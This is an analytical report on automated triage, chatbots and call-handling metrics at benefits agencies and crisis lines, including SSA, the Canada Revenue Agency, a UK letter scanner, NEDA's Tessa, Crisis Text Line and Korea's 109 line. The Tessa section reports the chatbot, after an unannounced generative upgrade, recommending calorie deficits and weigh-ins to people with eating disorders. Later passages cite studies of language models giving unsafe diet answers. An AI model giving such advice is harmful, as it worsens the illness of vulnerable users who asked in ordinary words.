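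Some of the other comparisons make the agency's improvement look larger. In August 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced a fall from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. Its table for Congress shows that the 34 minutes is the average for October to April of fiscal 2024, so the announcement compares a period that includes the winter peak with a single summer month. Bisignano also told Congress of an 89% improvement. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* points out that this figure is measured from the worst month on record, at 42 minutes.

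The 40% figure depends on the denominator. In the first seven months of fiscal 2026, automation served 13.2 million callers, which was 37% of the callers the agency served but only 27% of the calls it received.

Even so, the service has improved. Over the same seven months, employees on the national line served 22.9 million callers, 40% more than two years earlier. Field office employees answered 20% fewer calls, which offset part of that gain, but the combined total was still about 12% higher than in 2024. Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) say that the agency has moved its bottlenecks around, which is only partly right because employees also answered more calls overall.

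A headline wait of 0.6 minutes could mean that staff now answer almost immediately and few people need a callback. It could also mean that nearly everyone who can't get through at once takes a callback. Readers would need the average callback time to know which is true.

### Canada's tax agency

The Canada Revenue Agency collects taxes and pays benefits such as the Canada Child Benefit. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada went further than the American auditors and checked whether callers got the right answer. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), its auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 to ask human agents general questions about taxes and benefits, and checked 153 recordings of real calls.

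| Subject | Accurate answers in test calls | Recordings, general questions | Recordings, questions about the caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) reports 92% accuracy, based on the agency's own monitoring of more than 100,000 recordings a year. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account, where agents did much better. If individual-tax calls split the same way, overall accuracy on them would be between 78% and 84%.

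The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's website chatbot. It answered two correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five. The test was tiny, and a chatbot that was right 70% of the time, the threshold Charlie had met in internal testing, would do that badly in about 7% of such tests. Still, the comparison with the public tools is embarrassing for a system that had cost more than 18 million Canadian dollars. In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie with a generative version. The agency claims about 90% accuracy in pre-release tests but says it can't confirm the rate in real use without reviewing every conversation, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Checking a few hundred randomly chosen conversations would give a good estimate.

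Charlie's two out of six beats the 17% that human agents scored on individual taxes, though the questions weren't the same. Handing a question to a human improves the answer only if the human is more likely to get it right. The Canadian agents had little incentive to know more, because accuracy and completeness made up only 9% of their performance scores, while handling calls quickly and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. In one case, the agency's reviewers identified a wrong answer, but nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

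In autumn 2024 the Social Security Administration resumed "call deflection", which sends callers to the automated system without offering them a human agent. It deflected 8.6 million of the 32 million calls it received in the year to March 2025, and more than 4 million in April 2025 alone. Of the callers who reached a human agent, 18% did so within 15 minutes, against a target of 65%, and the average wait was 31 minutes. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its surveys covered less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who never reached a human agent.

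Callers from Canada's northern territories did get through quickly. The phone system recognises their area code and moves them up the queue, and the auditors' 17 test calls from there met the target. The system prioritises these callers using information it already has, and the agency could do the same for people whose benefit it has just stopped.

In September 2025 the finance minister ordered a 100-day improvement plan, and the Canada Revenue Agency rehired staff. The agency now reports the share of "unique callers" it answers each week, which rose from 84% in November 2025 to 95% by January 2026. The taxpayers' ombudsperson objects in *Service Improvement Request* that this figure doesn't show how long people waited or whether they could speak to a live agent. It also doesn't count repeat attempts, so someone who gets through on her fourth call in a week counts as answered, despite the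 three failed calls. Repeat calls are common, since the agency gets 25 to 32 million calls a year from 16 to 17 million people, according to its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026).

The ombudsperson's *Annual Report 2025–2026* says the agency increased its use of deflection when average waits passed 30 minutes. Deflection takes people out of the queue, so it shortens the measured wait whether or not they get help.

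### A scanner for letters in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to rank the people who write to it, not to answer them. Its software reads about 25,000 letters a day and flags writers who may need urgent help. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record the department published on 27 November 2025, describes the tool as in live use. "Whitemail" is post that doesn't come on one of the department's own forms, including letters in which people explain in their own words what has gone wrong.

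The system works in five steps:

1. It turns the scanned letter, including handwriting, into text and removes personal details.
2. A language model called BART compares the letter with eight themes, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and financial hardship.
3. If the score for a theme is high enough, the letter goes on a daily list with its reference number and theme.
4. A team checks the list and passes cases to the relevant benefit office or to staff who support vulnerable people.
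5. Letters that the scanner doesn't flag get an ordinary label, such as "change of address".

BART is small and old by current standards, with about 406 million parameters. Its developers trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The department's system turns each theme into a statement, such as "this letter is about suicide", and the model estimates whether the letter implies it. The model can therefore pick up a sentence like "since you stopped my money I can't see the point any more", which a search for the word "suicide" would miss.

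The design has sensible limits. A person reviews each flagged letter, the scanner doesn't decide anyone's entitlement, and the usual handling of post continues. If the scanner misses a letter, the writer should be no worse off than before, unless staff come to assume that an unflagged letter is safe. The scanner can't replace a crisis service, because letters take time to arrive and the list comes out once a day.

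Before launch, the developers tested the model on only 15 or more invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It made no mistakes. But a model that missed 18% of letters about suicide would still have a 5% chance of getting 15 out of 15 right. The perfect score is also weaker evidence because the developers used the same documents to set the thresholds, and because invented letters are probably clearer than real ones.

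Since launch, staff have reviewed the scanner's output every day and adjusted the thresholds. This catches false alarms but not missed cases, because the output lists only flagged letters. Suppose 250 of the 25,000 letters come from people at risk, and the scanner flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. The daily list then has 720 names, of whom 225 are at risk and 495 are not. Another 25 people at risk are among the 24,280 unflagged letters. If staff raise the threshold to shorten the list, its precision will improve, but it will miss more people at risk. The department reports improved precision after its adjustments but gives no figure for missed cases. It also says it identified "no key risk" at any stage, even though the scanner can miss suicidal people.

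To find missed cases, staff have to read letters that the scanner didn't flag. In this example, reading a random sample of 200 a day would turn up about one missed case a week, or around 50 a year, which is enough to estimate the miss rate and see what kinds of letter the scanner gets wrong. Reading the letters that scored just below the threshold would probably find more missed cases for the same effort.

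## Tessa, the chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close its human-staffed helpline and keep promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Two days before the helpline closed, NEDA took Tessa down because it had been recommending diets.

### The helpline and the union

NEDA had run the helpline since 1999. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, or about 270 every weekday. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers at a time. Many volunteers had recovered from eating disorders. One of them, Katy Meta, remembered a suicidal 11-year-old girl who had told her parents about her illness. They said they "didn't believe in eating disorders".

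Contacts to the helpline had more than doubled since before the pandemic. Abbie Harper, who worked there, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that contacts involving suicide, self-harm or child protection had nearly tripled. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. In summer 2022 the staff petitioned for more colleagues and ongoing training. Harper wrote that they got no meaningful changes and began to organise a union.

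The dates of the vote and the union's legal charge come from two federal labour board records, NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023) and NLRB's *NEDA* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Helpline staff vote 4 to 0 for a union |
| 27 March | The labour board certifies the union |
| 31 March | NEDA tells the staff it will close the helpline and lay them off |
| 3 April | The union files a charge over the dismissals |
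| 24 May | National radio reports the closure |
| 30 May | NEDA takes Tessa offline |
| 31 May | The labour board approves the withdrawal of the union's charge |
| 1 June | The helpline closes |

### Why NEDA closed the line

NEDA's managers blamed the closure on legal risk and long waits. Vice president Lauren Smolar said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that waits of a week or more were unacceptable. In an email to volunteers, managers wrote that NEDA now had a legal duty to report cases of self-harm, suicidality and child abuse, which was raising its insurance premiums. Chief executive Liz Thompson told VentureBeat that NEDA had been considering the closure for three years. The managers denied that the union had anything to do with it.

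Harper called the closure "union busting, plain and simple". The staff heard the news four days after the union's certification, which supports her claim, but the labour board never ruled on it. Meisenzahl (2023) reports that the union negotiated severance pay instead, partly because it expected that if NEDA lost, it would reinstate the staff and then lay them off again legally. Both accounts could be partly true, because an organisation that has considered closing a service for years may still decide when to close it because of a union.

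By the end of May, Thompson was calling the idea that NEDA meant Tessa to replace the helpline "simply not true". That claim is harder to accept. *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders* (Wells, 2023) quotes a recording of the call on 31 March, in which board chair Geoff Craddock announced the end of the helpline "with a transition to Tessa".

### A scripted course for women at risk

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, built Tessa with colleagues after NEDA funded them in 2018. They already had an online course called Student Bodies, which used cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce people's worries about weight and shape. The course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to The Hospitalist, which made it too expensive to offer widely. Tessa was supposed to provide some of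 the moderator's encouragement automatically.

Tessa led users through an introduction and eight short conversations about subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. The researchers wrote its replies in advance. Software from the vendor, then called X2AI and later Cass, classified each user's message as positive, negative or unsure to help Tessa give a suitable reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. That is fair, but choosing the wrong reply from a list is a more limited failure than inventing one, because experts can read the whole list beforehand.

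Prewritten replies could still do harm. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports a review of 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to take a moment for a pat on the back. The researchers changed the praise to neutral thanks, which no longer rewarded the answer but still ignored it. Tessa had a crisis module that referred people to a crisis line when it detected certain keywords. It went off nine times. At least one of these was a mistake, set off by a user who wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself".

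### The trial

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 352 of them to Tessa and 348 to a waiting list. The women's average age was 21.

| Outcome, compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight and shape | d = −0.20 | d = −0.19 |
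| Overall eating disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |
| Belief in the thin ideal, depression, anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is small. It means the average Tessa user improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list, where 50% would mean no effect. The odds are more impressive. If 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed free of an eating disorder for six months, odds 2.13 times as high would mean that about 89 of every 100 Tessa users did, which would be a good result for a cheap automated course.

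Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research council, called the study's design "very preliminary" because it compared Tessa with no intervention. The study doesn't show whether Tessa would have helped more than a leaflet or a conversation with a volunteer.

The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who did not yet have an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues excluded people who screened positive for one, even a mild form, and gave them details of NEDA's treatment directory and helpline.

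NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Accounts differ on whom it was for. Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist that NEDA would offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as those at high risk. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA meant it only for visitors at risk.

### How Tessa came to recommend a diet

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its answer mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa told her how much weight she could lose each week and recommended a daily calorie deficit. The advice reminded her of what she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was ten, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered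 dieting advice* (2023). *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) reports that Tessa also recommended regular weigh-ins.

Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram. NEDA dismissed her claims at first but deleted its statement once there was evidence for them, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots.

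Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that the company had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in 2022. The feature let Tessa compose answers that nobody had written or checked. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change, that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, and that its answers came with disclaimers. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA, which was getting the service free and thought the original closed system was still running. Both organisations apologised.

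It is unclear who was right about the contract, but NEDA had already had a warning. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa told Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders organisation, to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack". Rauws said this wording was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. So Tessa was using wording its designers didn't recognise seven months before Maxwell's conversation, which was reason enough to find out what else had changed.

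Thompson blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" and said that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off. But Maxwell had asked an ordinary question. A rate per message also makes the risk look smaller than a rate per conversation would. If Tessa sends 20 messages in a conversation, up to 2% of conversations could be affected, or as many as 1,400 among 70,000 people a year. The true number would probably be lower, because bad messages tend to come in the same conversation.

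### Evidence from the wrong group

The women in Tessa's trial didn't have eating disorders, while many of the helpline's callers did. The callers also included children and a woman of about 67. Even if Cass had never changed the software, NEDA would have had no evidence that Tessa helped most of the people who were about to lose the helpline. A lesson on healthy eating might reassure a student who worries about her weight but give someone with anorexia another rule to follow.

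Chatbots can be tested on people who are already ill. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a scripted chatbot with people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Developers built another chatbot, Alex, for people who screen positive but aren't in treatment, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*.

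### New software with old evidence

*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in this field, treats the case as proof that flaws can occur despite a randomised trial. They can, but the criticism is a little unfair to this trial, because the researchers had tested a different version from the one that failed.

A trial of this size can also miss rare dangers. If one user in 500 received a harmful reply, there would be about an even chance that none of the 352 women would see one. Developers need to read transcripts as well, and Chan and colleagues recommended doing this even after a program is finished, since any later change could introduce new problems. Their own review took at most 60 hours over six months, plus eight meetings. An afternoon of asking the upgraded Tessa about food would probably have revealed its problem, since Maxwell found it with a follow-up question.

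### Safe for most people, dangerous for these callers

Maxwell rightly said that Tessa's advice "might sound benign to the general listener". Many slimming programmes recommend a modest calorie deficit, and *Private Yet Social* (2024) notes that tracking food is typically harmless or helpful for the general population. But people with eating disorders may see restriction as progress towards a personal goal rather than a symptom. They can therefore ask for dangerous help in an ordinary way, and an accurate, kind answer can make their illness worse.

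Checking the answer alone is therefore not enough, because its safety depends on who is asking. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), including Fitzsimmons-Craft, put 97 questions from an eating disorder forum to three recent language models. The models received each question on its own and with 16 versions of a short biography, and another AI model graded the answers. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography. When a biography mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. The models seem to give safer answers when users disclose the illness, which is little help to people who hide it or don't know they have it. The answers also varied with the user's stated body size, which fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin people.

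For *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a specialist clinician rated 268 answers from three smaller, older models. The clinician judged up to about 30% of answers to neutral requests unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts, such as when the user disclosed an eating disorder. Today's leading models may well do better, but a December 2026 news report, *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026), still said that chatbots' diet advice could worsen eating disorders.

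Suppose 1,000 people ask a general chatbot for a weight-loss plan and 50 of them have an eating disorder. Refusing everyone would protect those 50 but deny ordinary help to the other 950. NEDA had a much easier choice, because people who open a chat on an eating disorder charity's website are much more likely to have an eating disorder. Tessa didn't need to detect which users were at risk. NEDA and Cass could have blocked weight-loss advice for everyone, and the few users who wanted ordinary diet tips could have found them elsewhere. A disclaimer is a poor substitute for blocking the advice, since Tessa told people to consult a healthcare provider about losing weight but still gave them the diet.

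The same reasoning applies to other organisations with an unusual group of callers. For example, a debt charity's chatbot should treat suggesting a larger overdraft as dangerous by default, even though a bank's chatbot can reasonably mention one.

### Nobody to hand over to

When the researchers tested Tessa, people who were too ill for it could contact NEDA's helpline, but they lost that option when NEDA closed the helpline. In its closing notice, NEDA referred people in crisis to the 988 suicide line and to Crisis Text Line, a separate organisation, without a warm handover to either.

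People who weren't in immediate danger lost more when the helpline closed. An 11-year-old in Greece had contacted it because she was afraid to tell her parents that she might have an eating disorder. A volunteer told her that it wasn't her fault and discussed how she could explain the illness to them. Neither suicide lines nor Tessa were designed for that kind of conversation. Gizmodo found that Tessa couldn't respond properly even to "I hate my body".

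### Whether the helpline was itself unsafe

NEDA had a serious argument for closing the line. Volunteers without crisis training were talking to suicidal children, and some people waited more than a week for a reply. Someone who reaches such a service in an emergency may be worse off than if they had gone straight to trained counsellors. Paid staff monitored every emergency and could take over the conversation, but there were only five or six of them.

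The staff largely agreed with this description and had asked for more people and better training, but they disagreed with NEDA about the remedy. Sending crisis contacts to 988 deals with the most dangerous conversations and much of NEDA's legal risk, but it isn't a reason to stop answering everyone else. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, asked why NEDA couldn't have both a human helpline and a chatbot that directed people to a crisis line when necessary. That would have cost more than closing the helpline, and NEDA may not have had the money, but it would have kept volunteers doing the work they were good at.

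Another American charity, the Alliance for Eating Disorders, shows that a more professional service is possible. According to its own *What Is an Eating Disorder Helpline?*, licensed clinicians talk to callers, and call back within 24 hours if all of them are busy. However, its line may handle far fewer contacts than NEDA's did. It received a record number of calls in summer 2023, but a psychologist there told Meisenzahl she couldn't be sure the closure of NEDA's helpline was the cause.

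### What NEDA offers now

In June 2023 Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. As of October 2026, NEDA's website menus list neither a chatbot nor a helpline. Visitors can take a free, confidential screening test, search for treatment and read about eating disorders. Scripted chatbots remain in use elsewhere. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one during its first six months of public use.

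## Suicide lines with software ahead of the counsellor: Crisis Text Line, Seoul and 988

When NEDA closed its helpline, it referred people in crisis to Crisis Text Line and to 988, the American suicide line. Human counsellors answer at both, but software usually handles people first. It may ask questions, choose a call centre or decide who goes to the front of the queue. Seoul has planned a chatbot that supports callers until a counsellor is free.

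### How Crisis Text Line ranks the people waiting

Crisis Text Line is an American charity that has offered free support by text message since 2013. Volunteers with about 30 hours of training handle most of the conversations. Paid supervisors with mental health qualifications monitor the conversations and handle the most dangerous cases.

Crisis Text Line first sends each texter automated messages with a link to its terms of service and a question about what the crisis is. A model uses the answer to estimate how likely the person is to be at immediate risk of suicide. The people with the highest scores move ahead of those who texted earlier, and the next free volunteer takes whoever is at the front of the queue.

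The volunteer then asks in turn whether the person is thinking about suicide, has a plan, has the means and intends to act soon. If the danger is imminent and the two of them can't agree on a way to stay safe, a supervisor can call the emergency services. The model therefore affects only how long someone waits, and people make the decisions that follow.

Early versions relied heavily on individual words. The charity's analysts looked for words common in conversations that ended with a call to the emergency services, and reported that the name of a common painkiller was about 16 times as predictive of such a call as the word "suicide". This makes sense because people contacting a suicide line also use the word "suicide" about passing thoughts, past attempts and worries about a friend, while someone who names a medicine may be describing a plan. The charity later moved to a neural network,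 which can also take account of how words combine.

### How accurate the ranking is

Crisis Text Line has said that its model identifies 86% of texters at severe, imminent risk from their opening messages, and that most high-risk texters get an answer within five minutes. The 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how many other people the model flags. Suppose 10,000 people text the line and 100 of them are at imminent risk. If the model flags 86 of those and 990 (10%) of the others, only 8% of the people it flags are at imminent risk. That would be a very poor basis for sending the police, but it is good enough for ordering a queue, because a false alarm only means that someone gets a volunteer sooner than they needed to.

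The 14 people the model misses wait longer than they would without it. Suppose 100 people are waiting, ten of them at high risk, and a volunteer becomes free every 20 seconds. If people are answered in order of arrival, the average wait is about 17 minutes. Now suppose a model flags nine of the ten and 18 others, and those 27 are answered first. They wait about 5 minutes on average, while the other 73, including the high-risk person the model missed, wait about 21. If more flagged people text in the meantime, they go ahead of that person too.

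A line can limit this harm by raising people's priority the longer they wait, so that no one stays at the back indefinitely. It can also score each new message and invite people to keep writing while they wait. Someone who opens with "hey" and explains herself two minutes later could then still move up the queue.

The 86% may also leave out the most serious misses. The charity needs a volunteer's assessment to know who was at imminent risk, so it can't count people who gave up before reaching a volunteer, some of whom may have left because they had decided to attempt suicide.

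Peer-reviewed research on the line has covered its conversations more than its ranking. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analysed surveys and counsellors' reports on more than 85,000 texters from 2017 and 2018. Nearly 90% of the suicidal texters said the conversation had helped, and nearly half said they felt less suicidal by the end. The study had no comparison group, and people who had a bad conversation or stopped replying were probably less likely to fill in the survey. The result is still encouraging evidence that volunteers can help, which is the reason for connecting texters to them quickly.

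Better evidence on ranking comes from Cerebral, a telehealth company whose patients send messages between appointments. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) tested a fairly simple model on 102,471 messages from October 2022. It detected 98% of messages about crises such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, and 66% of the messages it flagged were about real crises. Crisis specialists typically saw flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes, down from about nine hours before the company introduced the system.

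Most of that gain was possible because the messages were mixed in with thousands of routine ones about prescriptions and appointments. On a suicide line, nearly everyone is distressed and waits last minutes, so ranking can save less time and it is harder to tell who is most urgent. Cerebral's figures are a better guide to what a benefits office could achieve with its post or web messages than to what Crisis Text Line achieves.

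### The deal with Loris

In 2018 Crisis Text Line set up a company, Loris.ai, whose software helped customer-service agents word difficult messages. The charity gave Loris data from its archive of conversations after removing names and other identifying details. It owned part of the company and expected a share of its revenue. The charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, ran both organisations for a time.

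The arrangement became a scandal on 28 January 2022, when Alexandra Levine reported on it for Politico. Crisis Text Line responded that the data was anonymous and secure, that its terms of service disclosed the sharing, and that Loris existed to make customer service more humane while supporting the charity's work. Three days later the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. It said Loris hadn't accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The researcher danah boyd, a board member who had voted for the arrangement, wrote that this had been wrong.

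The weakest argument in the defence was that texters had consented. They received a link to long terms of service while texting about a crisis. Very few can have read them, and a person who urgently needs help isn't in a good position to refuse.

Removing names protects people better, but a conversation can still identify someone if it mentions, for example, a small town, a rare illness and a recent accident. None of the reporting showed that anyone had been identified. The more likely harm was a loss of trust, because people who fear that a company will read their messages may not send them. Nobody knows how many people the news discouraged from writing.

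The financial argument deserves more sympathy. Volunteers still need training, supervision and software, and money from Loris could have paid for some of this. If a charity explained such a deal plainly and asked people for consent afterwards, when they were calmer, some would probably agree. Crisis Text Line would have had less data this way, but it could have answered its critics.

Few people objected when the charity used the same archive to train its ranking model. Texters' consent to that use was no better, but it benefited other people in crisis, as a texter might reasonably expect. Loris used the texters' conversations to help companies deal with customers. The volunteers had also done the emotional work unpaid, and their patient replies became material for a commercial product. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, was campaigning against the arrangement before Politico reported on it.

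### Seoul's plan for a chatbot called Maeumi

Seoul's city government runs a 24-hour line separate from South Korea's national suicide line, 109. In October 2024 the city announced a plan to more than halve its suicide rate by 2030, Asia Business Daily reports. The rate had reached 23.2 per 100,000 people in 2023. According to Borneo Bulletin's *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030*, the city intended to increase the line's staff from 12 to 30 by 2026 and to offer text messages, the messaging app KakaoTalk and a chatbot. If staff work 40 hours a week, 12 people can keep about three on duty around the clock, and 30 can keep about seven.

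On 2 February 2026 The Korea Herald reported that the chatbot, Maeumi, would support callers until a counsellor was free. This is more cautious than NEDA's idea because a person would still take the call. A caller who hears a recorded apology for ten minutes may hang up, and a decent conversation might keep her on the line.

Whether that works depends on details such as these:

- whether callers keep their place in the queue while they talk to Maeumi
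- whether telling Maeumi about a plan gets them to a counsellor sooner
- whether the counsellor sees what they told it

A handover is warm only if the counsellor sees what the caller told the software. If a caller mentions a suicide plan and nothing changes, she may reasonably conclude that nobody is listening. No results for Maeumi appear to be public yet.

### Why 109 was missing half its calls

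Calls to the national line show how severe the shortage of counsellors was. In January 2024 the government merged several hotlines into a single number, 109, so that people would have only one to remember. The old lines received 219,650 calls in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. The new number received 322,116 in 2024 and 352,914 in 2025.

The 109 line received an average of 1,118 calls a day in the first three months of 2026 and answered 532 of them, or 48%. Its 103 counsellors could handle at most 580 a day, so they were working at 92% of capacity. These figures came out after the Maeumi plan, but the growth in calls had been visible for two years.

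A chatbot that answered before the counsellors could not have done much about the unanswered calls by itself. Even if it had persuaded all 586 unanswered callers to stay on the line, the counsellors had room for only 48 more calls a day, so the other 538 callers would still not have reached a counsellor. They might have had a useful conversation with the chatbot, but it would have been replacing a counsellor rather than helping them wait for one.

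The health ministry announced on 31 May 2026 that it would hire 97 more counsellors, for a total of 200. If the new staff work at the same rate as the existing ones, the line will be able to answer about 1,126 calls a day, barely more than it was receiving. Between 4 pm and 3 am the line gets 63.5% of its calls, or about 65 an hour, compared with 31 an hour during the rest of the day. If the ministry spread its 200 counsellors evenly, they could answer about 47 calls an hour, so some evening calls would still go unanswered while some daytime staff sat idle.

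People who can't get through often call again, so 1,118 calls come from fewer people than that, and the number of calls should fall as the line answers more of them. But answering more calls may also bring back people who had given up on the line.

### Help for the people on hold

The ministry planned two ways for people to help callers who were on hold. From June, callers could choose to go straight to counsellors at Lifeline, a Korean organisation with long experience of suicide prevention. From July, a rapid response team would check whether those on hold were in urgent danger. Staff doing this triage can notice things that a model reading a first text message would miss, such as slurred speech. But the checks take staff time, and someone who hangs up within a minute may never speak to the team.

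From November, AI was also due to help counsellors write their reports, cutting the time per report from 20 minutes to 5. This could matter more than any chatbot. If conversations average 30 minutes, each case would take a counsellor 35 minutes instead of 50, leaving time for 43% more calls. The original 103 counsellors could then handle about 830 calls a day, and 200 could handle about 1,600, which would finally give the line spare capacity.

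The saving depends on how carefully counsellors check the drafts. A summary that leaves out a remark about a suicide plan could mislead whoever takes the person's next call. The ministry also wanted AI to go through past records and refer people to local case workers if they had, for example, financial problems. That could give people practical help, but callers to a suicide line may not expect the government to use their records this way.

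### The results so far

Hiring was too slow to meet the need, so in July the government sent nine volunteers from a Seoul community organisation to 109 for a month to fill in until new counsellors started, according to 이데일리's *자살예방상담전화 상담 공백 메운다…새마을회 자원봉사자 긴급 투입* (2026). In September the government expected around 1,000 contacts a day even over the Chuseok holiday, when families gather, according to 이데일리's *추석에도 하루 1000건 울리는 ‘109’…자살예방상담 24시간 가동* (2026).

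The ministry had promised to have all the new staff at work by October. On 16 November President Lee Jae-myung wrote that the increase from 103 to 200 staff was still under way and that he would push to speed it up. He was responding to the death of a man in his fifties who had asked 109 for help several times without getting proper support, according to *李 “개똥밭에 뒹굴어도 이승이 낫다고 하지 않습니까”…109 도움 못 받은 50대 사연에* (이, 2026).

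An answer rate counts each call separately, so it doesn't show cases like his. A phone system can recognise a number that has called several times that day and move it up the queue, much as Canada's tax agency does for callers from the northern territories. This would produce false alarms, because some frequent callers are not in immediate danger. But it needs no language model, and it would reach people who call repeatedly without getting through.

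### How 988 finds a counsellor

988 is a network of more than 200 independent crisis centres in the United States. People have been able to call or text the number, or chat on its website, since July 2022. The federal mental health agency, SAMHSA, oversees the network, and a non-profit administrator runs it. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happens before a counsellor answers.

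A caller first chooses from a menu that includes local support, Spanish and a separate line for veterans. The system then sends the call to a centre near the caller's approximate location. It still routes texts by the phone number's area code, so someone who moved from Ohio to Texas and kept her number will probably reach a centre in Ohio. SAMHSA plans to start using approximate location for texts by April 2027. The system routes web chats by the postal code people enter in a short survey beforehand.

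If no local counsellor answers a call within about two minutes, it goes to a national backup centre. For texts and chats the limit is five minutes. Local counsellors know more about nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams, so the network gives up some useful knowledge to answer people sooner. That seems right, because someone in danger needs to talk to a person before getting a referral.

The backup centres work only in English, so contacts in Spanish, unlike those in English, have no maximum time in the queue. GAO also describes a specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people that ended in July 2025. Congress has since restored the funding, and in March 2026 SAMHSA was still working out how to bring the service back.

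### What the auditors found about capacity

The network sent about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to crisis centres between July 2022 and September 2025.

| Contact method | Growth in volume | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | about 87% | Rose |
| Texts | about 260% | Went up and down |
| Chats | about 23% | Went up and down |

Pressure has grown most on the texting service. SAMHSA set a goal that by September 2026 local centres would answer more than 90% of the texts and chats they receive. GAO found that the agency set goals, collected data on them and used the data to judge progress, which is better than the Social Security Administration did with its phone line. English-language texts and chats that local centres don't answer go to backup centres, so missing the goal doesn't mean abandoning those people.

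The 988 measures cover volume, answer rates and speed, so they don't show whether the person was safer afterwards. They may also leave out people who gave up early. The system uses a postal code to send a chat to a local centre, so someone who closes the survey before entering one probably isn't counted as a contact. SAMHSA could publish how many people start the survey and leave before reaching a counsellor. If many do, shortening the survey might help more people than answering faster.

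The survey also asks about suicide, but the answer is of limited use for ranking people because most say yes. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline crisis chat interventions*, Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) found that 84% of people using the network's chat service, before it took the number 988, reported current or recent suicidal thoughts in the survey. Moving all of them to the front hardly changes the queue. Questions about a plan, means and timing would separate people better, but someone who types the answers into a form may need an immediate response.

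### The duty to act on imminent risk

The network has had a written policy on imminent risk since long before 988. Draper, Murphy and colleagues (2015) explain it in *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline who are at imminent risk of suicide*. A person is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes, from the conversation, that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves soon unless somebody acts. A score or keyword alone is not enough to meet this definition.

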